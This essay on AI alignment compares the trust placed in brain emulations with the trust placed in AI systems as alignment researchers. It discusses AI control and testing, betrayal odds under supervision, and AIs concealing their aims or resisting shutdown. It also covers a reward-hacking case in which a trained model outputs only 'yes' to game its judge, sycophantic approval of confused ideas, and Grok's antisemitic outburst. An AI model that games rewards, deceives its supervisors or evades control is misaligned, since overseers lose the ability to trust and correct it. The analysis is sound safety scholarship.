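Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) argue in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* that the danger seems to depend heavily on whether attackers or defenders have the advantage in computer security. If owners can essentially enforce their property rights in processing time, emulation looks comparatively safe. If processing time is easy to steal, emulation is more likely to destabilise relations between states, presumably because emulations need processors as people need food and land. An emulation who could seize processors could evade any limit on her speed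 or number of copies.

Eckersley and Sandberg also think emulation would be safer if it came sooner, because slower computers would make its effects more gradual. They suggest, with less confidence, that scanning brains before neuroscientists fully understand them may help, because more emulations would then exist at the start.

Their case for open development also depends on security. If owners can protect the computers that run emulations, openness appears to make the technology safer. If computers are deeply and unavoidably insecure, openness may make it more dangerous. They see some reasons to expect that computers can be secure, so they tentatively favour open scientific methods and open-source software. Openness would presumably let outsiders find faults and make it harder for one group to get far ahead. It would also give a working program to anyone who could steal a scan and enough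 processors. But a project could publish its program without releasing the researcher's scan, which is what most needs guarding.

Good security doesn't prevent misuse by an emulation's lawful owner. Even a trustworthy emulation can belong to a company that isn't, and in Bradley and Saad's story the company prepares special editions of Emma for militaries and totalitarian regimes. The blog Cold Takes warns that whoever sets up a virtual environment for digital people could keep control of it for a long time, for example by building in software to reset the community. Resetting people would stop them from organising against the owner, because they would forget any earlier efforts.

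Sandberg's remedies, as Chomanski reports them, include strict privacy, encryption, tamper-resistant hardware, and legal protection or ownership of the hardware an emulation runs on, since it is in a sense her body. Chomanski doubts these rules would be enough, because the people writing and enforcing them would be as self-interested and fallible as the owners. He cites studies finding that mandatory reporting and child-protection investigations had no effect on children's wellbeing. He would prefer competing protection companies that emulations could hire and dismiss, or competing countries whose citizenship they could choose.

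Chomanski's plan assumes that an emulation has money. If copying drives wages down to the cost of hardware, as Shulman expects, the emulation will have nothing left to pay a protector. She would also need to be able to move herself elsewhere, and a bad owner would deny her that.

Both sets of proposals would weaken honest supervisors as well as dishonest owners. If an emulation owns tamper-resistant hardware and her thoughts are encrypted, nobody can torture her, pause her or check what she is planning. If she can change protectors, she can leave a strict one for a lax one, and the emulations with the most to hide would have the most reason to do so. One compromise is to require several independent groups to agree before anyone can pause or restore her. That would make abuse harder, but in an emergency the groups would have to agree quickly.

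### What testing would do to her

An emulation of a person plausibly has the same claims as a person against confinement, deletion and endless testing. Bradley and Saad use emulations to show that these claims conflict with making a powerful mind safe. They start with emulations partly because useful ones are not imminent, so nobody yet has an incentive to discount their interests. People can therefore judge the treatment of emulations more dispassionately than the treatment of AI systems that companies may be selling in a few years. Bradley and Saad then apply the argument to those AI systems.

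The company that makes Emma uses methods such as confinement, surveillance and changing her goals, which are central to current and foreseeable approaches to alignment. Bradley and Saad find ten ways this plausibly wrongs her. The company creates her as a tool, knowing what it will do to her, and destroys many versions of her in the process. It makes her suffer, deceives her, brainwashes her, watches her constantly, exploits her labour and confines her. It also stunts her abilities and gives her no say in the rules she lives under. A company that avoided all ten might still harm her in ways that no human has experienced or can imagine.

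Emma is an extreme case, and Bradley and Saad say they are not predicting how a typical emulation would fare. Her makers combine scans of thousands of people and spend more than ten million subjective years correcting the result before its first limited release. A faithful copy of one decent woman should need no such correction, which is the main reason to start with her. But if her colleagues aren't sure that she is decent, or that the copy is faithful, they will want to test her, and the less they trust her, the more testing they will have to do. The tests require deception, surveillance and confinement, and usually end in deletion.

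The researcher might agree to be tested. Bradley and Saad doubt that Emma could give valid consent, because her makers shape her mind before she can be asked and deceive her too thoroughly for her consent to be informed. The researcher is better placed to consent, since she could agree before her scan and would know what the tests involved. But the emulation is the one bound by that agreement, and she may change her mind. If she objects, her supervisors can restore an earlier version of her that still agrees. They could do this for years and truthfully report that every trial began with a willing subject.

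They could also edit her so that she enjoyed being tested. That would change her motives, and her colleagues would no longer know whether she was still the woman they had trusted.

Another defence is that nobody can be sure an emulation is conscious. Bradley and Saad reply that even a 1% chance that Emma's interests matter about as much as an ordinary human's would require a justification, and that a lower estimate would be unreasonable on current evidence. If a thousand trials each end by deleting a copy, a 1% chance that each deletion kills a person means ten expected deaths. Someone who thinks deletion is like forgetting an afternoon will deny that it kills anyone. That view may be right for a copy that ran for ten minutes, but it is much harder to accept for one that spent a century ruling a simulated world.

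Bradley and Saad argue that having a good life on the whole would not justify the tests on Emma, even if her makers gave her plenty of pleasure to make up for them. They cite an example from the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, who says that having supported a colleague's pay rise would not entitle him to punch her in the nose. Pleasure given to a later version of Emma also cannot compensate an earlier version that the company has deleted.

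The company might also argue that a less scrupulous rival will win if it slows down. Bradley and Saad point out that every company can reason this way, which helps create the race they are all worried about. Alignment pessimists have a stronger excuse, since they believe the alternative is human extinction. But their plan has governments halt AI development first, which should remove the rival and much of the hurry unless the halt looks likely to collapse. Bradley and Saad want developers to delay creating minds like Emma's until they have resolved these problems, though they don't claim that ethical alignment is impossible.

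### The same limits on an AI system

Salamon calls emulations a relatively known quantity because they have human values. Yet she hopes to get some of the safety from testing emulated people repeatedly, restarting them from the beginning and confining them to carefully designed roles. She illustrates this with the Panopticon, a prison design in which inmates never know whether a guard is watching, and concedes that moral objections might prevent it. If the researcher's colleagues would trust her emulation only under such an arrangement, their trust rests partly on limits as well as on her human origin. Trust in people has always depended partly on limits, but engineers now have to supply the ones that biology used to impose.

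Engineers can also pause, slow, restore and repeatedly test an AI system, but this doesn't make it as safe as the emulation. Suppose the emulation has a 5% chance of attempting a betrayal, the AI has a 50% chance, and supervisors stop 99% of attempts by either. The chance of a successful betrayal is then 0.05% for the emulation and 0.5% for the AI. The AI is still ten times as likely to betray its supervisors successfully, but the gap has shrunk from 45 percentage points to 0.45. Human origin adds little to safety when supervision works that well. It matters far more if a mind can defeat its supervisors, as pessimists expect of a superintelligence, and any mistake about the emulation's character then matters far more too.

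Strict limits may also be easier to justify morally for an AI system than for an emulation. Bradley and Saad argue that some near-term AI systems will have enough plausible signs of consciousness to deserve moral consideration. But if an AI system is less likely than an emulation to have interests like a person's, confining or deleting it is less likely to be a serious wrong.

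## Whether trusting emulations but not AI researchers is consistent

Supervisors can control an AI system as tightly as an emulation, so alignment pessimists need some other reason to trust only the emulation with alignment research. Some critics think the pessimists don't have one.

The accusation of inconsistency came up in the online thread where Yudkowsky told humanity to "back off and augment". One commenter called this basically OpenAI's alignment plan, only worse. OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, once had a team that meant to get AI systems to do the alignment research. Someone replied that enhancing people is a problem in biology, since everyone presumes people are aligned and the task is to make them more intelligent, while OpenAI's plan is a problem in computer science, since everyone presumes the AI is intelligent and the task is to align it. Someone then questioned what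 this presumes about people, saying that if a person could become far more intelligent without becoming misaligned, it would be much easier to argue that developers could align an AI directly, and nobody would need to enhance anyone.

### Trusting a mind that nobody can analyse

That reply quoted an older argument by the commenter jdp, responding to *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies*. In that 2023 essay, Soares complained that AI developers train enormous networks on enormous amounts of data without understanding the minds that result. He recommended other routes to a good future, such as uploading. He called it "fraught with peril" too, but expected the perils to be more surmountable.

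According to jdp, the disagreement was about how far anyone can trust a complex system without being able to work out its behaviour from its parts. On jdp's reading, Soares thinks nobody can trust such a system nearly enough to make it a superintelligence. But jdp argued that nobody can work out a person's behaviour from her neurons either, so Soares should be just as frightened of people with IQs above 300 who still have ordinary status drives and animal instincts. He should also stop presenting himself as a transhumanist, someone who wants technology to take people beyond their biological limits, jdp argued.

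The accusation of inconsistency succeeds against anyone whose only objection to AI is that nobody understands it. Parts of Soares's essay read that way. He says most complicated processes are rather horrifying when one looks closely at how they work, and he recommends being horrified in advance. His examples are office politics, old computer code and the human eye, which he says is installed backwards. The eye is part of human anatomy, so it is hardly evidence that a brain deserves more trust than an artificial network.

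Another of Soares's examples raises a bigger problem for uploading. Suppose a country tests whether Bob would make a good dictator by letting him play dictator of his town for a while. Bob behaves well, but the townspeople could still beat him up or deny him the job, so his good behaviour is little evidence of what he would do with a real army. Soares uses the example to argue that laboratory tests can't show what an AI would do once it could really betray its makers. But Bob is human, and the researcher's emulation would be in the same position as him if her colleagues gave her decisive power.

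None of this proves that preferring uploads is inconsistent, because pessimists don't claim that uploads are safe. Someone who puts the chance of disaster at 40% with uploads and 95% with AI can consistently distrust both and still prefer uploads, if they have a reason for the difference.

The argument that an AI's values might survive enhancement if a person's can doesn't address whether each mind starts with good values, and a mind that keeps its values through enhancement will also keep bad ones. Suppose, for illustration, that an emulation has a 90% chance of starting with good values, an AI has a 10% chance, and good values have a 50% chance of surviving enhancement in either. The chance of ending up with a good superhuman mind is then 45% for the emulation and 5% for the AI. If new evidence raises the chance of survival to 90% for both, these figures become 81% and 9%. The AI's chance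 has improved, but the emulation is still nine times as likely to turn out well.

### Evidence that needs no analysis

The pessimists need to explain why the starting chances differ so much. Rob Bensinger, then a colleague of Soares's at MIRI, offered a reason in a footnote to *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023). He says people are usually relaxed about other people's plans because the plans are either weak or made by human brains, which share a common psychology. He adds that AI systems lack that psychology and won't stay weak indefinitely.

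This is a decent answer to jdp, because knowing about shared psychology doesn't require any analysis. Thousands of years before anyone knew about neurons, people knew that most parents love their children, because they had watched many parents and new parents are built in much the same way as earlier ones. But Bensinger's two reasons are close to human origin and biological limits, and an enhanced emulation keeps only the human origin. By his own account, people should be less relaxed about the emulation's plans than about anyone else's.

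A commenter in the augmentation thread put the difference another way. Current AI systems produce good outputs, but pessimists suspect that the process behind those outputs has nothing to do with being nice. There may then be no niceness to preserve as the systems become more intelligent. People, in the commenter's view, are at least somewhat nice on the inside and should stay that way if nobody changes their brains too radically.

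Twenty years of good behaviour counts in the researcher's favour, but an AI's good behaviour counts for little because developers train an AI until it behaves well. Suppose 90% of strangers are decent, that decent people always get through a year without cheating, and that the others manage it half the time. A stranger who gets through the year is then about 95% likely to be decent. But if an AI has a 10% chance of caring about people, and training makes it behave well for the year whether it cares or not, the chance is still 10% at the end of the year.

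An AI can still earn trust in situations that its training didn't cover. Suppose a caring AI would pass every unfamiliar test, while an uncaring one would pass each test 80% of the time, independently of the others. Passing ten tests would then raise the chance that the AI cares from 10% to 51%. So the pessimists' reply is an argument for better tests as well as against trusting AI. It also applies to an emulation if engineers have retrained her until she passes their tests.

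In *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, a page on their book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares reply that "a predictor of birds does not become a bird". Training can make an AI seem friendly in conversations like those it was trained on, but they doubt that whatever produces this behavior will make the AI deeply friendly once it is more capable and has invented new options for itself.

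The slogan needs qualifying, because an emulation is also a program that predicts what a brain will do next. The objection doesn't apply to an emulation, but only because it predicts by following the same rules as the brain, which is how Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish emulating a brain from simulating one. If engineers replace an emulated researcher with a smaller network trained to imitate her, that network is a predictor of the researcher, and anyone who applies the slogan to AI should apply it to the network too.

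The comparison with birds also exaggerates the gap between predicting something and doing it. A program that predicts a bird's flight doesn't fly, but one that predicts what a kind person would write, and then writes it, has done at least some of what the kind person does. The important question is whether it would keep acting as a kind person would when its predictions stopped being a good guide.

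Yudkowsky and Soares use human diets to show how that might go wrong. Our ancestors appeared to care about eating healthy meals, but the drives that led them to eat well on the savannah don't reliably do so in a civilisation that can make Oreos. The example is meant as a warning about AI, but it involves human drives, which an emulated researcher would also have. An office where one night lasts 333 days is at least as different from the researcher's old life as that civilisation is from the savannah. In the pessimists' favour, people who eat too many Oreos still want something that other people understand.

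### What an AI inherits from human writing

A language model isn't wholly alien either, since it learned from what people wrote. It ranks well below an emulation in fidelity, but that ranking concerns evidence about one person. A model might inherit much from humanity in general without resembling any particular person.

A language model does seem to inherit at least an understanding of human values. As evidence, jdp points to constitutional AI, a training method in which a language model judges answers against written principles and its judgements steer the training. When a principle mentions an abstract idea such as freedom, the trained model's behaviour moves towards it, which would be hard to explain if the judging model didn't understand what freedom meant. Anthropic's constitution for Claude relies on a similar understanding.

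Soares answers that a convincing reply to a moral question mostly shows that a model can predict what people would say or want to hear, and reveals little about what the model pursues. Some of Byrnes's acquaintances could answer quiz questions about honour without caring about it, so people can also know about a value without holding it. But other readers of Soares's essay asked how anyone could know that a model predicts human preferences without sharing them, and what observation would settle it. I think this is a fair complaint, because the claim that an AI doesn't care is a finding about AI only if some result could count as evidence that it does.

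Part of the dispute is whether training an AI is more like evolution or more like bringing up a child. Soares compares it to evolution, which selected people for leaving descendants and produced people who like ice cream frozen but not melted. A critic objected that evolution only sets the conditions in which minds grow. People come to like ice cream by eating it and finding it rewarding, which makes learning look much more predictable.

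Someone who also disliked the evolution comparison defended Soares's conclusion by imagining a demigod who designs the first humans. She wants them to leave many descendants, so she gives them a powerful way of learning and a set of innate drives, each chosen for a sensible reason. Soares's worry would still apply, since they might grow up to care about the things their drives reward and not about having descendants. On this view, upbringing is a good comparison for AI training, except that developers have to choose the drives as well as the lessons. An emulation already has drives that produce people the emulated person's colleagues like.

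A model lacks other things besides innate drives. It has learned to write like thousands of incompatible people, so its good behaviour in one conversation might belong to a character it drops in the next. Much of what keeps people decent, such as a friend's silence after an unkind remark, is also probably missing from its training text because nobody writes it down.

It is reassuring that an AI lacks some human traits. KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go extremely well, doesn't stop anyone from switching it off. A commenter pointed out that people generally would resist being switched off, and the researcher's emulation would have the human wish to go on living. The comparison is weak, though, because KataGo has no goals beyond the board, and another commenter noted that nobody has yet seen how a much more powerful goal-seeking system would respond.

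### From a careful humanity down to Claude

The participant in the discussion of Claude's constitution who ranked candidates for unlimited self-improvement, from a very careful humanity down to a random human, placed nonhuman minds lower still. The highest of these was a civilisation of octopuses or chimpanzees that had become wise enough not to kill itself with AI, followed by an individual octopus or chimpanzee, and finally Claude. The participant felt each step down would be a real tragedy, except perhaps the step from a careful humanity to the best individual.

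The list's author ranked minds by "intuitive goodness" but couldn't connect this clearly to the probability of a good future, and minds vary a lot within each category. The author was also unsure how bad the bottom of the list would be. An octopus civilisation might keep a nature reserve for humans if it gave special weight to creatures that already existed. If it cared only about creating the most valuable beings, it would probably find a better use for the space. The author thought most minds would take the second view, perhaps even in social species, and guessed that about 1% of individuals in those species might stay kind.

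The author ranked actual humanity far below the careful humanity at the top of the ranking. In more than 90% of possible futures, the author considered it roughly equivalent to Claude, because people will probably kill themselves with an AI of about that rank.

The list shows that someone can rate an uploaded stranger far above an AI without thinking the stranger safe. The order at the bottom is the hardest to defend, because it puts an enhanced octopus above Claude. Octopuses last shared an ancestor with humans hundreds of millions of years ago, and they have no moral upbringing and little social life, while Claude has at least learned from a vast amount of human moral argument. Ranking the octopus higher assumes that being an evolved animal counts for more than any amount of human culture. Millidge, who thinks the morals people want are mainly cultural, would presumably reverse the order,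 though nobody has evidence about enhanced octopuses.

The list also ranks candidates for unlimited power, which is a different job from research. Someone could agree with the whole ranking and still want Claude to check a proof for mistakes.

### How present AI systems behave

Yudkowsky and Soares describe present AI systems as helpful most of the time, with regular, spectacular mishaps. Their main example is from 2025, when Elon Musk's company xAI instructed its AI, Grok, not to shy away from politically incorrect claims as long as it could support them well. Grok went on to call itself "MechaHitler" and make antisemitic accusations. Musk tried changing the instructions and complained that the problem lay in the underlying model.

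A decent employee whose manager told her to be frank wouldn't become a Nazi, so the episode is good evidence that Grok lacked anything like a settled human character. It is weaker evidence that an AI can't do honest research under supervision, because Grok misbehaved openly. The pessimists worry more about an AI that conceals its aims, and the episode provides little evidence about that risk.

More encouraging evidence comes from inside the networks. According to jdp, the strings of text that pessimists often mention because they make a language model behave bizarrely are an ordinary software mistake. They were left over from an earlier version of the training data, and the model had never learned anything about them. If researchers disable part of a trained network, later parts often correct the resulting errors without retraining. Adding random noise to the numbers that represent words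 can even improve performance.

Brains also recover from damage, so this makes the two look more alike. But surviving random damage is different from surviving training that pushes in one direction, and jdp gives an example of such training. While building a constitutional AI system, jdp used a model to answer yes-or-no questions about pieces of text. The judging model was more likely to say yes if the text itself contained the word "yes". The model in training therefore became slightly more agreeable, then started every sentence with "yes", then used it several times in each sentence, and finally wrote nothing else.

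The standard safeguard is a penalty for straying too far from the original model's way of writing. It failed because even the original model is likely to follow five yeses in a row with a sixth. Stopping the training early hides the problem, since training has already begun to shift the model towards answers the judge rates highly. Averaging the trained model with the original works better, but it means making a misaligned system and then repairing it, which jdp agrees obviously wouldn't work with a superintelligence. jdp would prefer to reward good ways of reaching a goal as well as the goal itself, and thinks human memory does something similar.

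A researcher noticed the fault, understood it and found several remedies, so it does not prove that alignment is hopeless. But the fault was easy to notice. Engineers who retrained an emulation to score well on tests could cause the same kind of problem, and the emulation would be much better at hiding it.

jdp also concedes something that matters for both kinds of mind. If a powerful AI has a mistaken idea about physics, its experiments will fail and it can correct the idea. If it has a mistaken idea about human values, nothing in the physical world need push back. The same is true of an emulation who loses some of her sympathy. Only other people would object, and she might be thinking too fast to hear them.

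All this evidence may also soon be outdated. In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes says he expects developers to move to AI that works more like a brain, a bigger change than the one that produced today's language models. If he is right, Grok's outburst and the good behavior of language models are both weak evidence about the systems that could eventually replace alignment researchers.

### Why an enhanced person would do better

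Carlsmith is more willing than most pessimists to consider both AI researchers and emulated humans. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), he says there is a real chance of safely handing alignment research to AI, though there are many ways to fail. He aims for an "alignment MVP", an AI that people can trust to do this research at least as well as top human experts. If developers can't build one, people could give up on superintelligence or turn to "enhanced human labor", for example through whole brain emulation.

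He sees a clear advantage in enhanced humans, because the available ways of enhancing people might provide human-like values by default. Building a trustworthy AI researcher plausibly requires some success in giving AI systems such values, which is part of the original problem. But he adds that anyone who thinks even trustworthy AI researchers would fail needs to explain why enhanced humans would succeed.

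It is fair to ask why someone would trust emulations but not AI researchers, because human origin solves only one of the difficulties. Replacing AI researchers with an emulation of a human researcher helps if the AIs fail because they secretly want something else. But if they are honest and the problem is too hard for them, an equally honest emulation of equal ability will fail too. In Yudkowsky's account, augmented people would become clever enough to stop fooling themselves about what works, and he said that any group that still needed his hints should "wait and augment harder".

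This story alone is no reason to prefer people, since developers could also make an honest AI cleverer. To prefer the emulation, pessimists have to believe that her honesty would withstand more enhancement than the AI's would. Her innate drives are some reason to believe this, but only as long as the engineers don't alter them.

Carlsmith's case for using AI at all depends on the shortage of people. In *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment*, he describes a world where vast numbers of very clever AI systems can advance AI while safety research waits for a few slow humans. An emulated researcher running at ordinary speed in a single copy would add only one more. Speeding her up and copying her could relieve the shortage, but would also make her hard to supervise and leave nobody to object if she went wrong.

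Her colleagues would also have to judge her results, and readers of *Can we safely automate alignment research?* disagreed about how hard that would be. One reported finding two very different figures for how long brain cells take to reabsorb a chemical signal, about 10 milliseconds and about 1 millisecond. Repeating the experiments would give the same two figures. The reader thought one figure rested on an unstated and mistaken assumption about what the experiment measured, and suspecting this takes a certain kind of thinking.

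Carlsmith answered that once somebody has suggested such an explanation, others can often test it, and that much alignment research is like ordinary science in this way. He is more worried about the parts that resemble philosophy, where neither experiments nor proofs help much. His critic replied that a person can usually check an AI's claim that something is missing from an analysis, but nobody can verify its claim that nothing is missing. AI systems already tend to approve of confused ideas to please whoever proposed them.

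Yudkowsky and Soares go further and doubt that people can tell good alignment plans from bad ones even now, when humans write all the plans, nobody is trying to fool anyone and there are years to think. If developers kept sending an AI's ideas back until they found no flaw, they might end up with an idea too complicated for them to evaluate rather than one that works.

"It looks fine" is no easier to verify when it comes from an emulation than when it comes from an AI researcher. The emulated person's record is evidence of her honesty and of her judgement on problems her colleagues could follow. A panel of AI systems, or of her own copies, would add less assurance than it seems, because its members would tend to miss the same flaws.

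Another commenter suggested that a million fast AI systems with Stalin's abilities would have a better chance of seizing control than of doing good alignment research. Carlsmith expects AI to gain the two abilities at about the same time. But Stalin was a person, so a project that uploaded the wrong person could also end up with emulations that are better at seizing control than at alignment research.

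### What each verdict would commit people to

Suppose a decent person remained trustworthy after every change, including copying, a thousandfold speed-up, retraining and gaining decisive power. Pessimists about AI could then have everything they hope for from uploading, including thirty years of research in eleven days. But they would have to accept that good values can withstand intense selection for performance, so their case against AI would depend entirely on how hard it is to give an AI good values in the first place. Optimists who accepted that good values are this robust would need to succeed only once, with an AI still weak enough for people to examine and correct, and could enhance it freely afterwards. However, any mistakes the examiners missed would also survive the enhancement. jdp, who has argued that errors about human values tend to compound, could hardly accept that trustworthiness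 survives every change.

The evidence about emulations best fits the view that trust survives some changes to a mind but not others. A single faithful copy of a person, running at ordinary speed and perhaps even with a larger memory, would keep most of her colleagues' trust, but ten thousand fast copies selected for their test scores would keep very little. A pessimist who agrees can still prefer minds of human origin, but loses most of the speed and numbers that made uploading attractive, so any halt to AI development would have to last much longer.

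That pessimist would also need to say how much editing is too much. In a discussion with Carlsmith, someone proposed that instead of building superintelligent AI, people could carefully keep becoming more intelligent, perhaps forever, and accepted that this would make them ever more artificial. At some point an enhanced emulation would be an AI system with a human ancestor, and a consistent pessimist would have to trust it accordingly. If she trusts emulations by degrees, she should do the same with AI, and she would need a better reason to refuse all help from AI researchers than that they aren't human.

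Under this middle verdict, optimists would have to explain why a mind with a weaker claim to human values would come through conditions that would corrupt a good person. AI systems already run fast and in many copies, and developers retrain them all the time. The best answer is that an AI has never lived in any other way. The researcher's colleagues know her only from her life with a body, whereas tests of an AI are tests of a mind that is already copied, fast and retrained. The evidence about AI is therefore more relevant, though not necessarily more favourable. Optimists would also need their tests to cover much greater ability and power than present systems have.

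Perhaps the researcher could not be trusted after any of the changes, because she was good only while other people could stop her. Pessimists who believed this would have to give up uploading and most kinds of enhancement. They could still consistently oppose superhuman AI, as did the critic who wanted an indefinite AI pause, but jdp would be right that little of their transhumanism was left. Bensinger's appeal to shared human psychology would also fail, because humans would have been trustworthy only because they were weak.

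The conclusion that humans are no more trustworthy than AI would give optimists no reason to trust AI, though they might welcome it. They would have to rely on limits that other people could enforce, and keep strengthening those limits as the systems became more capable. Even an AI that did exactly what its owner wanted would then be dangerous, because it could free the owner from the limits that had made him behave decently.
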